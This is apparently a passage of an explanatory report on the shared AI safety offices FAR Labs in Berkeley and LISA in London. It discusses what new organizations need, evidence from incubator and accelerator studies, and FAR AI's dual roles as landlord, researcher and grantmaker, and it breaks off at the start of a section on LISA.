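# Shared Offices for New AI Safety Organizations: FAR Labs in Berkeley and LISA in London

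## What a new AI safety organization needs, and what a shared office offers

FAR Labs in Berkeley, California, and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) are shared offices for people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. One body runs each office, and several organizations and individuals use it. FAR AI, a nonprofit research institute, opened FAR Labs in March 2023. LISA opened that September and has since become a charity.

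FAR Labs and LISA both house young organizations and independent researchers, and LISA also hosts training courses and fellowships. In October 2023, FAR AI counted about 30 members at FAR Labs, most of them from four anchor organizations. These are tenants large and steady enough to supply much of an office's membership and income. LISA now needs far more room than it has. According to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026), it has agreed to take 82,000 square feet on six floors of a new building at King's Cross and plans to move in 2027.

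### From a grant offer to a first hire

Much of what these offices supply is mundane, and its value is easiest to see in the first year of a very small group. Suppose two researchers in London, Hanna and Joel, have finished a training programme together, and a funder offers them $400,000 to pursue their project for a year. The pair are invented, but the sum is based on a September 2023 proposal by Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started the London organization Apollo Research. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year, to cover salaries, computing, food, office and equipment.

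Hanna and Joel could each take a personal grant, as many independent researchers did, but a project that plans to hire people needs a legal entity to receive its funding. That means a company or charity with directors or trustees, accounts, and a bank account in its own name. Getting full charitable status can take a while. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry, which covers LISA under its registered name, gives a registration date of 14 January 2025, sixteen months after the office opened. The registration process itself may have taken less time, since an organization can trade as a company before it applies.

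A new organization can avoid the wait by using a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives and manages grants for a project without its own legal entity. Apollo Research began that way in 2023 under the nonprofit Rethink Priorities. It planned to leave after six to twelve months but had not decided what legal form to take afterward. A sponsor would provide Hanna and Joel with both a legal entity and a bank account, and its finance staff would keep the books. Sponsors usually take a percentage of the grant in return.

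A new organization also needs someone to sign employment contracts, deduct tax and pay into pensions, starting with the founders' own. If the fiscal sponsor does not employ a project's staff, the project can use an employer of record, which legally employs people on behalf of another organization and handles payroll and compliance. Visas also depend on who the employer is. In Britain a new company, like any employer, needs a Home Office licence before it can sponsor a skilled worker, such as an engineer from Toronto.

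A landlord can explain the visa forms and recommend a lawyer. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who helped to found LISA, listed immigration support among its services in an early account of the office. They also listed fiscal sponsorship and an employer of record, but marked both as "upcoming". The description of FAR Labs on FAR AI's *Programs* page mentions neither service. So if Hanna and Joel had taken a desk at LISA in its early days, they would still have needed someone to hold their grant and run their payroll.

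A commercial lease can commit a tenant for years, and a group with twelve months of money is a poor risk for any property owner. The London market has also tightened. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand*, reported that AI firms took more than 700,000 square feet of offices there in the first half of 2026, more than double their total for all of 2025. Hanna and Joel would probably rent two desks in an ordinary commercial coworking space instead. A specialist office has to offer more than that, because ordinary coworking also includes furniture, internet and cleaning.

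Running an office involves dozens of small jobs besides handling the lease. When FAR AI advertised for a Co-working Space Manager in 2025, the duties included ordering food and supplies, controlling access to the building, dealing with cleaning and maintenance firms, running the room booking and visitor systems, and rearranging the office as membership changed. The job was full-time and paid $90,000 to $125,000 a year, in an office that served over 40 people. Two founders with $400,000 could not afford to hire someone for this. In their own office, they would do a smaller version of the same work themselves, in hours meant for research.

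FAR Labs supplies adjustable desks, 4K monitors, wired internet and meeting rooms that range from single-person call booths to an event space for 50. LISA gives the programmes it hosts full workstations and access at all hours. Groups normally still pay for their own laptops and rented computing power. FAR Labs also serves lunch and dinner every day, which saves the founders some errands and lets them eat with the other tenants.

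By the tenth month Hanna and Joel want to hire an engineer. Apollo Research's 2023 funding appeal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, put the yearly cost of one such person in London at $150,000 to $250,000, including benefits, visa sponsorship, computing and overheads. Three months of that would take $37,500 to $62,500 out of the first grant, and the founders would need new money almost at once. They also need to find the right person. Someone at the next desk may be able to help, if they have just interviewed a good candidate but had no job to offer, whereas a landlord or sponsor is not much use for this. A shared office can also help the founders find critics and collaborators. A colleague who knows the field can spot a flaw in an experiment in ten minutes, before the founders spend a month on it.

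| Task | Who can take it over |
|---|---|
| Legal entity, bank account, grant accounts | Fiscal sponsor |
| Contracts, payroll, tax | Employer of record, or a fiscal sponsor that employs staff |
| Visas | The legal employer; a landlord can advise |
| Lease, desks, internet, cleaning, food | Landlord |
| Laptops and computing power | The group itself, from its grant |
| Finding a first hire | The group itself, with leads from peers |
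| Critics and collaborators | Peers; a landlord can arrange talks and introductions |

Founders must do some work themselves, whatever agreements they sign. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one*, by an operations specialist with twelve years in other parts of the nonprofit sector, lists four common failures: having no board or decision rights, putting off compliance work until a funder asks for it, having no regular rhythm for coordinating people, and hiring in the wrong order. The specialist advises that a researcher who founds an organization should often hire someone to run operations before hiring another researcher. The specialist admits to being new to AI safety and gives no cases from it, so the advice is carried over from other fields.

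Hobbhahn, who had just started Apollo, was less worried about operations. He had feared beforehand that they would hold Apollo back, but stopped worrying once he found plenty of good operations staff and outside help. He thought operations mattered little for a handful of people trying out an idea for six months. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Apollo had a fiscal sponsor and enough money to start. But if Hobbhahn is right about very small groups, an office may save Hanna and Joel few hours in their first six months, and would save them more only when they start to hire.

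### Shared office, incubator, accelerator

People in the field use "incubator" and "accelerator" loosely. The EA Forum's *FAR AI* page calls the institute a "research incubator and accelerator", and Fox and colleagues put FAR Labs and LISA among the "incubators" that the field needs. In stricter usage, an incubator helps organizations start and survive their first years by providing space, services, advice or money. An accelerator is a fixed-length programme that trains and mentors a group of new organizations, often with funding.

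A shared office need not do either. It can rent desks to an established institute and a new startup on the same terms, without trying to help the startup last. Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open* describes a programme that offered more deliberate help. It let would-be founders test how well they worked with a possible co-founder, and gave them mentors, contact with seed funders and a stipend on request. An office without such a programme may still work as an incubator if new organizations survive because they work there. Whether FAR Labs and LISA work this way depends on how their tenants fare.

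### Trained researchers without jobs

Hanna and Joel represent a real surplus of people who want to work on AI safety. By 2023, several cohort programmes, which are courses or fellowships whose participants start and finish together, were producing such people. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a BlueDot Stories podcast episode with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, presents the programme as one of the field's most ambitious sources of talent. Fox describes ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) as a four-to-five-week machine learning bootcamp with a focus on AI safety. Although it is called an accelerator, it trains individuals, not organizations. LASR Labs runs regular research training cohorts in London.

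Existing organizations did not hire at the same pace. Hobbhahn estimated that there were between 2 and 20 capable people for each available place, depending on the standard. The lower figure counted people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and the higher figure counted those who could do so within half a year with decent mentoring. He based the estimate informally on Apollo's own applications, the people he saw other organizations and training programmes reject, and MATS graduates who struggled to find full-time work. He also wrote that his piece was "certainly biased", as he had just founded an organization. Fox and colleagues described the same difficulty finding work after MATS, though they too were making a case for something they had built. The claim that capable people outnumbered places is more believable than Hobbhahn's ratio.

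Many of those without a job worked alone, funded by grants. Hobbhahn thought this was a stopgap that suited few people, because hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, most people did better work in a team, and the money was hard to get. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 had removed a large donor. Replying to his essay, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, a major funder now called Coefficient Giving, said the funder aimed to spend more on AI safety, but that someone who started an organization after reading the essay would not necessarily find it easy to raise money there.

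Hobbhahn's remedy was to start more organizations. He guessed that between 100 and 500 people worked on alignment full time. He thought a handful of existing employers might be able to grow the field tenfold every four years, but probably not every two years, the rate he favoured. He also thought little would be lost if a new group failed, because most of its members would otherwise have contributed nothing to AI safety and could take their experience to another employer. He therefore advised groups of two to five to work together for about half a year with independent funding to see whether they got on. He named the London AI safety hub as a good place to try this.

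Critics answered that the field lacked good research plans and people able to mentor newcomers, and that new organizations would have neither. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, supports the objection about mentors. It finds a strong supply of young technical researchers but a shortage of senior ones to guide them. Kidd, who was also on LISA's founding team, sided with Hobbhahn in November 2025, arguing in *AI safety undervalues founders* that training programmes and incubators had arrived later than they were needed.

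A shared office can lower the cost of starting a small group and give junior researchers access to any experienced people who work there. It cannot settle this dispute, because it doesn't create salaries or senior researchers.

### What the office is supposed to add

Both offices are based on a theory of change, a stated chain of steps from an organization's activities to its intended effect. The theory is that tenants will spend less time on chores, get better criticism and help from their neighbours, and gain some standing from having been admitted. This should improve their research and help more of their organizations last.

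The most obvious of these benefits is less operational work, which could in principle be measured in hours and money. The right comparison is a nearby commercial coworking space, which would also save Hanna and Joel many of those hours.

Peer density is the number of people doing related work who are within easy reach of one another. An ordinary coworking space offers an AI safety group almost none. Headcount is only a rough guide to how much a group will benefit, because a building with 40 researchers does little for Hanna and Joel if nobody there understands their problem or people rarely talk during the day.

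Recognition depends on the office turning some people away. If a panel that knows the field has admitted Hanna and Joel, a funder who has never heard of them may read their proposal with more patience, and a candidate may take their job offer more seriously. Recognition is also the hardest benefit to test. Suppose a Resident (in LISA's early rules, an individual member with regular use of a desk, as opposed to a visitor or affiliate) later takes a post at Google DeepMind. The office may have helped, or there may be a selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who was admitted rather than from what the office did for them. Telling the two apart requires knowing the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same person without the office, and a list of successful former tenants doesn't show that.

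## What research on business incubators and coworking spaces has found

The closest available test of what FAR Labs and LISA promise is research on ordinary start-ups. Economists have followed thousands of them through incubators, accelerators and coworking hubs, and the better studies also follow similar firms that were never admitted.

Selection effects are the main difficulty in measuring whether incubators help firms survive. Official German figures show that more than 90% of firms survive their stay in an incubator. *A control group study of incubators' impact to promote firm survival* (Schwartz, 2012) gives two reasons to distrust such figures. Incubators screen applicants on their business plans, finances and qualifications, so the firms most likely to fail seldom get in. The figures also leave out failures after a firm moves out, when it first has to manage without cheap rent and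 help. Testimonials from LISA's first tenants and the ratings that ARENA collects have a similar weakness, since they leave out people who did not get a place.

The best way to measure an incubator's effect would be to admit tenants by lottery from a pool of suitable applicants. Those admitted and those turned away would then differ only by chance, so the incubator would almost certainly be the cause of any large later gap between them. But Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019) noted in *Do Accelerators Work?* that it would be hard to get promising founders, programmes and mentors to agree to a lottery. Researchers therefore look for cases where admission happened to be nearly random. When they can't find any, they compare each tenant with a similar outside firm, but this accounts only for differences that were recorded.

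### Money and desks at Start-Up Chile

The Chilean government launched Start-Up Chile in 2010 to attract young companies from around the world. Each participating company received about $40,000, without giving up shares, and six months of space in a shared office. A cohort usually had about 100 companies. *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) examined 3,258 applicants to seven cohorts, 616 of whom took part.

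They used a regression discontinuity design, which relies on how the programme chose companies. Three to five outside judges scored each application, and the firm that ran the process ranked the applicants by average score. The government had already set the number of places, normally 100, according to its budget. A company ranked 98th was more likely to get in than one ranked 103rd, but it was probably no better, and their order may have depended on which judges read which application. If companies just above the cutoff later did better than those just below it, the programme probably caused the difference.

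In practice the line was blurred. Some companies turned down their places, and officials sometimes preferred an earlier-stage company from further down the list. Ranking above the line raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points. The researchers allowed for this with a "fuzzy" version of the design, which in its simplest form is a division:

effect of taking part = jump in the outcome at the line ÷ jump in participation at the line

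Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies just above the line were 2 percentage points more likely to raise money later. Only 16 in every 100 of them took part because of their rank, so the effect on those 16 would be 2 ÷ 0.16, or 12.5 points. This estimate applies only to companies whose admission depended on which side of the line they fell. The best applicants would have got in anyway, and the programme's effect on them may have been larger or smaller.

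The design fails if anyone can move a favoured company above the cutoff. Applicants did not know who their judges were or how they ranked, and no judge saw every application. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee also found no cluster of companies just above the cutoff. Companies on either side were similar in founders' age and nationality, staff numbers and earlier fundraising.

In a simple comparison, participants were 5.6% more likely than other applicants to raise money afterwards, even after adjustment for such traits. That advantage disappeared when the comparison was limited to companies just above and below the selection cutoff. There, money and desk space together had no detectable effect on fundraising, staff numbers or survival, and the estimates were positive or negative depending on the exact method. The advantage in the simple comparison may have arisen because the judges picked companies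 that would have done better anyway. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee also suggested that the programme might hasten success for some companies and failure for others, producing no effect on average. They found little sign that rejected companies had caught up by getting similar help elsewhere, as only 2% got into another accelerator.

The last four cohorts also had an "entrepreneurship school", which companies could compete to join two months after they arrived. Companies that won a place met monthly for half an hour with staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set goals and had to account for their progress. They also met prominent visitors and represented the programme at public events. Judges scored each company's five-minute pitch, and staff generally rejected those that scored below 3.6, an informal cutoff that neither competitors nor judges knew about. Reaching the cutoff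 raised a company's chance of a place by about 52 percentage points, a much larger increase than at the cutoff for the programme itself.

Adding the school to the money and desk space raised the probability of securing more funding by 21%. Average funding rose from $37,000 to $112,000 and average staff from 0.9 to 1.8, but the survival rate did not change.

The school result depends on few companies, since only 59 of the 276 that pitched won a place. The finding on the probability of new funding was significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%, and dropping one company from the data made it insignificant even at that level. Leatherbee also sat on the programme's advisory board during the research. The programme advertised the winners on its website, so some of the gain may have come from recognition, and the study could not separate this effect from that of the school's advice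 and deadlines.

Start-Up Chile's basic package gave new companies some money and a desk among about 100 other new companies, but it produced no measurable gain. Those companies came from many industries, though, while tenants of FAR Labs and LISA work on related problems and have more to offer one another.

### Neighbours within 20 metres

Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied what neighbours pick up from each other among 251 start-ups that rented rooms between August 2014 and January 2017 in one of the largest technology coworking hubs in the United States. Tenants did not choose their neighbours. Managers filled each vacant room from a waiting list, giving priority to technology firms over service providers and to local firms over others. If tenants had chosen their rooms, similar firms might have settled near each other and used the same tools without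 influencing each other. Roche and colleagues also checked that firms in nearby rooms had no more in common than firms further apart.

The researchers used floor plans to measure the walking distance between firms. To trace influence, they used a database that records which web tools each company's site runs on, such as analytics or error-tracking software, and when it adopted them. They counted each time a start-up adopted a tool that another firm on its floor already used. Across 10,840 pairings, a start-up was about 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool from a firm within 20 metres, or about two offices away, than from one further away. Beyond 20 metres, a firm on the same floor had no more influence than one on a different floor.

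Kitchens and other common areas extended the distance over which firms influenced each other. Firms 21 to 30 metres apart did so only if the route between their rooms passed through a common area. NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment* reports an increase of over 4 percentage points for those pairs.

Being close together made the most difference to firms that were unlike each other. It raised the chance of adoption by 3.7 percentage points when two firms had different industries and kinds of customers, but by only about 1.4 points when they were in similar markets, perhaps because similar firms would have found each other anyway. The hub also held a Friday lunch for about 250 people and recorded their order of arrival. Dissimilar firms were less likely to attend the same lunches, but those that did and also had rooms close together adopted the most from each other.

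LISA's new offices in King's Cross will be about four-fifths the size of the hub, which covers 100,000 square feet on five floors. If influence fades with distance as quickly there, a tenant will gain little from most of the people in the building, and the seating plan and the location of the kitchens could matter as much as the number of people. The finding about dissimilar firms is less encouraging for a specialist office, because AI safety researchers who have been through the same programmes may already know each other's methods and would then learn less from sitting together.

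The study is a limited guide to either office. Adopting an analytics tool is a much smaller decision than changing a research plan. All the firms were in one building, so the study cannot show whether they did better than firms elsewhere. Roughly 35% of tenants closed or left each year, and only eight in the whole period left because they outgrew their rooms. Start-ups with a moderately varied set of neighbours were the most likely to raise seed funding or more than $1 million, but only if they went to the lunches. Founders chose whether to go, so that result could reflect the kind of founder who attended.

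### Accelerators and the start-ups they nearly took

The evidence is stronger for short programmes built around teaching. Hallen and colleagues obtained confidential records from three leading American accelerators, covering four cohorts in 2011 and 2012. They compared 45 start-ups that were accepted with 217 that were nearly accepted. The choice was often hard, and one director recalled a selection meeting that lasted seven and a half hours.

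These accelerators did not rank the start-ups they nearly accepted, so the researchers had no cutoff to use. Instead, they used the founders' backgrounds and each start-up's earlier web traffic to judge how likely it had been to get in. They then gave extra weight to accepted start-ups that had looked likely to be rejected and to rejected ones that had looked likely to be accepted. The letters below stand for accelerators the researchers agreed not to name.

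| Cohort | Chance of still running or having been bought | Money raised | Web traffic after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, 2012 | 26 points higher | 171% more | 917% more |
| E, 2012 | 32 points higher | 47% more | 705% more |
| X, 2012 | 35 points higher | 47% more | 88% more |
| E, 2011 | 21 points higher | No clear effect | 33% less |

Accelerator E's results varied widely between its two cohorts. The 2011 cohort raised no more money than the start-ups the programme narrowly rejected, and drew fewer visitors to its websites. The 2012 cohort did far better on both measures, and the directors thought the programme had improved. A new office or programme could likewise do little for its first tenants even if it later becomes much more helpful.

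Hallen and colleagues found that teams with an experienced founder gained more funding from taking part in an accelerator than teams without one. They had reasoned that if accelerators helped by lending a well-known name, founders with no record of their own would gain the most. From this result and about 70 interviews, they concluded that start-ups benefited mainly by learning from a concentrated series of conversations with mentors, customers and other founders. Other research suggests that recognition matters more. OECD's *Why does policy support incubation?*, a chapter in a 2026 report, cites a study in which winning a competition for new ventures raised the chance of outside funding by about 35%.

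These figures probably still reflect some selection, because the directors may have noticed things in interviews that aren't recorded in any database. The accelerators were also among the best of their time and accepted about 1.5% of applicants, so the results may not apply to an average programme.

### After tenants leave

Incubators that offer longer stays and cheap space have a weaker record on survival. Schwartz matched each of 371 firms that had left five German incubators with a similar firm that had never been in one. The data came from a business database that, unlike many official sources, keeps firms on file after they close. Over ten years, no incubator's former tenants survived at a significantly higher rate than the matched firms, and at three of the five, their chances were significantly worse.

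*Incubator Age and Incubation Time*, which covers 149 firms that had left German incubators, found that those that had stayed longer were less likely to survive afterwards. Cheap space might let founders put off hard decisions, but struggling firms might also stay longer because they cannot afford to leave. Swedish evidence is more favourable to incubators. Jutterström and Samuelsson's *Business incubators buffering effects on start-up performance*, which used data on all of Sweden's incubators from 2005 to 2015, found that additional protective support mostly helped firms' later performance or made no difference.

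Closing early can also be sensible. The OECD chapter suggests that startups in incubators may close sooner because mentors and investors help founders find out quickly whether an idea is worth pursuing. Hobbhahn was also not very worried about new AI safety groups failing.

Recent studies that pool earlier research find modest benefits on average. *Hatching and fledging?* (Murillo-Rojas, Brinckmann and van Essen, 2026) combined 39 studies of incubators, covering 55,219 firms. It found a strong effect on innovation, a small effect on growth, and weak or uncertain effects on survival, profit and employment. Incubators that linked firms to investors, customers and experts did better than those that mainly supplied subsidized space or administrative help. Esbri's *Incubators help ideas grow—but not always the companies*, a summary from a Swedish entrepreneurship institute, reports that the gain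 in innovation was clearest in early research and development and weaker for patents and new products.

*Do startup incubators enhance new venture performance?* pooled 22 studies and also found a positive average effect. An analysis of 21 accelerator studies, described in Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *New Publication in The Journal of Technology Transfer* (2025), found one too. But *A meta-analysis towards the effectiveness of startup accelerators*, by Seitz, Buratti and colleagues, also reported selection biases within the programmes. Pooling does not remove these biases, so if most of the original studies compare selected firms with unselected ones, the average effect also reflects how the firms were selected.

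### What carries over to research nonprofits

Success is harder to measure for most groups at FAR Labs and LISA than for these start-ups, and survival is an even poorer measure of quality. A start-up can eventually support itself from sales, so its customers provide a check that does not depend on investors. A research nonprofit usually has no sales and lasts as long as funders renew its grants. A good group can therefore close because a donor collapses, as FTX did, and a mediocre one can continue for years with a loyal donor.

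Money raised is a similarly flawed measure. Start-ups can approach many investors, who lose their own or their clients' money if they choose badly. AI safety groups depend on far fewer funders. An introduction from an office might help a lot in such a small field, or very little if the funders already know everyone. The Chilean and American studies cannot show which is true.

Safety research has no price, and it can take years to find out whether a paper on, for example, detecting deception in a model is important or useless. The closest match in the business research is the pooled finding on innovation, which favours the early exploratory work that many of these groups do. This is some reason for optimism about shared offices, though a company's research spending or product launches are very different from the value of a safety result.

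The findings about types of support probably carry over better, because they concern how people learn. There is little evidence that cheap space alone helps, and more evidence for regular advice and introductions. For Hanna and Joel, the equivalent of Chile's entrepreneurship school might be a monthly meeting with a senior researcher who asks whether they did what they promised last time. An office could arrange these meetings, but the field is short of senior researchers with time to spare. Hanna and Joel could also arrange the meetings themselves without renting a desk.

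Either office could easily borrow parts of these research designs. It could keep applicants' scores and check two years later how those who just missed out were doing, or it could assign desks at random and record who ended up working together. The difficulty would be small samples. In Chile, a single company was enough to put a main result in doubt even with 276 companies in the pitch competition, and FAR Labs has far fewer tenants.

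## FAR Labs in Berkeley, 2023 to 2026

FAR AI opened FAR Labs in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, when it was eight months old. It began in July 2022, spent most of that year under a fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, and incorporated as a nonprofit in October, according to its disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* records that FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices at the Lightcone Offices, a shared space in Berkeley, until it closed on 24 March 2023.

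### Why a research institute runs an office

The timing suggests a practical motive. FAR AI needed new desks anyway, and an institute that already pays for a kitchen, meeting rooms and someone to run them can host other people fairly cheaply.

In its end-of-year update, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), FAR AI explained that running an office was a way to support research it could not take on itself. It wished it could develop more AI safety research agendas, but its researchers and engineers were short of time. Only five of its roughly 12 full-time staff were technical. Most of the office work fell to operations staff. Three people ran FAR Labs, supported FAR AI's researchers and produced its events.

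According to the update, the office's goal was to "incubate and accelerate early-stage organizations and research agendas" through shared knowledge and mutual support. Two months earlier, FAR AI had described more modest aims, which an office could achieve without helping any new organization survive: a professional workplace with few distractions, a friendly culture in which people had interesting conversations, and more collaboration between members and outside researchers.

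### Anchors and later tenants

When FAR AI opened applications in October 2023, it hoped to add one to three organizations and a few independent researchers to its roughly 30 members. It was aiming for 40 to 50 people in total, and by December it had about 40.

The December update listed three organizations in the office, FAR AI itself, AI Impacts and MATS, along with several independent researchers. AI Impacts studies how AI is likely to develop, partly by surveying researchers. These three were probably among the office's four anchors, but FAR AI did not name the fourth. It may have been Encultured, which had also lost its desks when the Lightcone Offices closed, though neither of FAR AI's 2023 announcements mentioned it. AI Impacts and MATS both existed before FAR Labs, so the office at first mainly housed established groups.

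Anchors matter because an office's rent, internet and management cost about the same whether 30 or 40 people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 members share those costs equally and each anchor has eight people. If one independent researcher leaves, everyone else must pay about 3% more. If an anchor leaves, the remaining 32 people must pay 25% more, or a funder must make up the difference. Finding eight independent researchers to fill the desks would also take the staff much longer than finding one organization of eight.

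An anchor tenant that grows wants more desks close together, which a full office can provide only by moving other tenants or turning away new ones. If the anchor then leaves for its own building, the smaller tenants lose many of the experienced people they came to work near, and fewer people attend the seminars.

FAR Labs has some protection against this, because one of its anchors runs the office and is unlikely to leave. But that anchor has grown quickly. The figures below come from the December 2023 update, FAR AI's 2024 tax filing (as reproduced by Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofit accounts), the 2025 *Co-working Space Manager* notice and FAR AI's later recruitment material.

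| Date | Members of FAR Labs | Staff of FAR AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | About 40 | About 12 |
| 2024 | 40 to 50 | 22 |
| September 2025 | Over 40 | Over 30 |
| Later | 40 | Over 40 |

FAR AI listed itself among the organizations in the office, so the membership figures probably include its own staff. Many of its staff may work elsewhere, but if even ten of the people it has hired since 2023 work at FAR Labs, they take up a quarter of the places and leave less room for outside groups, even though the total has stayed steady.

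FAR AI has published little about who the other current members are. In October 2026, its *Programs* page listed the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds tools for forecasting and estimation, as a member organization. By 2025, MATS had begun using Lighthaven, another Berkeley venue, for its programmes, though its staff may have kept desks at FAR Labs.

### Desks, dinners and seminars

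Members can have a private office, a fixed desk or a shared desk, and in 2023 they could also use a gym. The choice of workspace suits groups that change size. Two founders could start at shared desks and take a private office after their first hire, without moving to a new building or signing a lease.

The main regular event is a Wednesday seminar, where researchers and founders present recent work for discussion. According to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024), that year's speakers included Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and senior safety researchers from the large AI companies, among them Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah and Sam Bowman. The *FAR Seminar* programme for autumn 2025 lists talks by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research on whether developers could simply train models not to scheme, and by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center on estimating very small probabilities.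 A new group would struggle to attract such speakers to its own office. In the first year, FAR AI also ran lightning talks, lunchtime lessons, workshops and happy hours.

Non-members also use the building. FAR AI invites some Bay Area researchers and technologists to work there part-time as "Community Collaborators" and lets visitors stay free for up to four weeks. It counted over 1,000 visitor-days in 2024, or about four visitors on an average working day. Visitors add perhaps a tenth to the number of people a member might meet at lunch, and they change more often than the 40 permanent members do.

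Some events bring in people from outside technical research. Guests at FAR.Labs' *Who Gets a Say in AI?* in 2026 received a day pass and could work in the office from 9 a.m. They could hear Jamie Joyce present a draft AI bill at the seminar, have lunch, and then meet the AI Safety Awareness Project, which runs workshops for libraries, churches and police forces. An evening event, Ai Salon's *The AI Safety Funding Landscape*, offered dinner and a discussion of whether donors' priorities sideline some kinds of research.

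It is harder to say whether all this contact changes anyone's research. FAR AI expected its coworking manager to track how people used the space and how satisfied they were, but its public updates give only numbers of members and visitors. The Lightcone Offices, where FAR AI and AI Impacts had both worked, are a discouraging precedent. One of the people who ran them thought that few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people who had known each other for a long time. FAR Labs' weekly seminar gives strangers a regular reason to discuss each other's work, but it may not lead them to start projects together.

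### The training planned for 2024

In October 2023 FAR AI said that, in addition to talks, it would begin offering programmes in 2024 to build members' skills in research and operations, and that other people in AI safety could take part. It particularly wanted to identify good practice and train members to build and expand effective teams.

FAR AI ran new programmes in 2024, but its descriptions of them do not mention a course in managing research or operations. The year-end review refers to residencies and retreats, and the tax filing describes a "team-in-residence" programme meant to support new organizations. This is the closest FAR Labs has come to the deliberate help an incubator provides, but the filing does not give the number of teams, how long they stayed or what became of them. A residency might have included advice on management, which would have mattered more than office space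 if Start-Up Chile is any guide, or it might have offered little more than a free desk for a few weeks.

FAR AI gave one new organization substantial practical help. Safe AI Forum, which organizes meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on the risks of AI, started as a project under FAR AI's fiscal sponsorship and became an independent nonprofit in 2025, according to FAR AI's *News* page. In its 2024 tax filing, FAR AI also listed a "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director" among its highest-paid employees, so it handled payroll for at least one sponsored project as well as holding its money. Such help could save a small group far more work than office space would. But FAR AI does not advertise sponsorship as part of FAR Labs membership, and a project could have either without the other.

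### Fellows at FAR Labs

The cohort programme MATS offers some participants a four-month extension after its ten-week main course to finish their research. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 11% of the 36 people on the extension from April to July 2024, or about four, worked at FAR Labs. About 16 worked at LISA, and the rest worked remotely. Those at FAR Labs could attend its talks and events, and MATS found that participants with desks at either office used them regularly.

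Immigration rules explain part of the gap between the two cities. Participants could get a visa to do independent research in London for up to six months, but the United States typically limited foreign visitors to three months, which was shorter than the extension. Some participants already lived in the United States, but they still tended to prefer working remotely to moving to the Berkeley office, and gave no reason beyond personal preference. Rent, family or a mentor in another city could have mattered more to them than anything about the office.

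Only 16 people answered the survey at the end of the extension, most of them from London, so the group was too small to show what FAR Labs did for fellows.

FAR AI has since planned its own fellowship. Its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* announced paid, full-time research posts of three to six months, starting in early 2026, that could lead to permanent jobs at the institute. Fellows could work remotely from any country, so the programme could grow large without filling many desks in Berkeley. It was designed more to supply FAR AI with staff than to help fellows found organizations.

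### Landlord, researcher and grantmaker

FAR Labs is now a small part of FAR AI and accounted for about 13% of its spending in 2024. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to double a research team of 15, start a technical governance division, set up fellowships and internships, and run more events. The announcement praises the office as a hub but includes no plan to enlarge it. In 2023 FAR AI called itself a "research incubator and accelerator". By November 2026 its home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, emphasized getting developers and governments to adopt safety methods, and its description of how the institute works did not mention the office. FAR Labs was still taking members and visitors then, and was roughly the same size as three years earlier.

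FAR AI does its own research, which can make it a useful landlord for a small organization. Its researchers test the safeguards of leading AI models and publish papers at the main machine learning conferences, so they are well placed to criticize a tenant's work. They also know people at the large AI companies and in government. FAR AI has built a computing cluster for its staff and partner organizations, but it has not said whether tenants automatically count as partners.

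FAR AI's interests can also conflict with those of its tenants. It is doubling its research team and may want to hire the same engineer as a two-person group in the office, and it can probably offer a more secure job. It seeks money from many of the funders that tenants depend on. It does paid work for AI developers that a tenant may want to criticize in public. When a room becomes free, FAR AI has to choose between its own new staff and an outside group.

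Grantmaking adds another difficulty, because FAR AI may decide both whether a group keeps its desks and whether to fund it. A tenant hoping for a grant might be slow to complain about the office or to point out errors in FAR AI's research. So far there is little sign of favouritism in FAR AI's grants. According to its tax filing, all $1.46 million it granted in 2024 went to recipients in Europe. The recipients named on its *Programs* page are academics at ETH Zurich and three American universities. FAR AI considers only researchers nominated by established experts, so a tenant can't apply directly, though working near those experts might improve the chance of a nomination.

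According to the filing, FAR AI also has a conflict-of-interest policy, and two of its three voting board members are independent. FAR AI has published much more detailed rules on consulting. It limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its total, says it will disclose the share that comes from consulting for them, and keeps the right to publish what it learns, except for confidential information. The same page has no rules for tenants that compete with FAR AI for staff or money, or that seek its grants.

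Coefficient Giving's role makes this more delicate. It is one of FAR AI's main funders and supplied the $12 million for its grants programme. Its partner foundation, Good Ventures, records that it also recommended $280,000 for FAR Labs itself. A small group that fell out with its landlord might worry about its standing with the largest funder in the field, even if nobody at FAR AI mentioned the dispute. No tenant has publicly reported such a problem, but people who depend on a landlord's goodwill have reason to keep quiet. FAR AI could reduce the worry by publishing a rule that bars staff who manage memberships from helping to choose grantees.

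## LISA in London: its founding and what its first tenants reported

LISA began with MATS, a training programme that runs its main course in Berkeley and had been sending some participants to London to finish their research. This differs from FAR Labs, which began with a research institute that needed desks for its own staff.

### From Moorgate to Old Street

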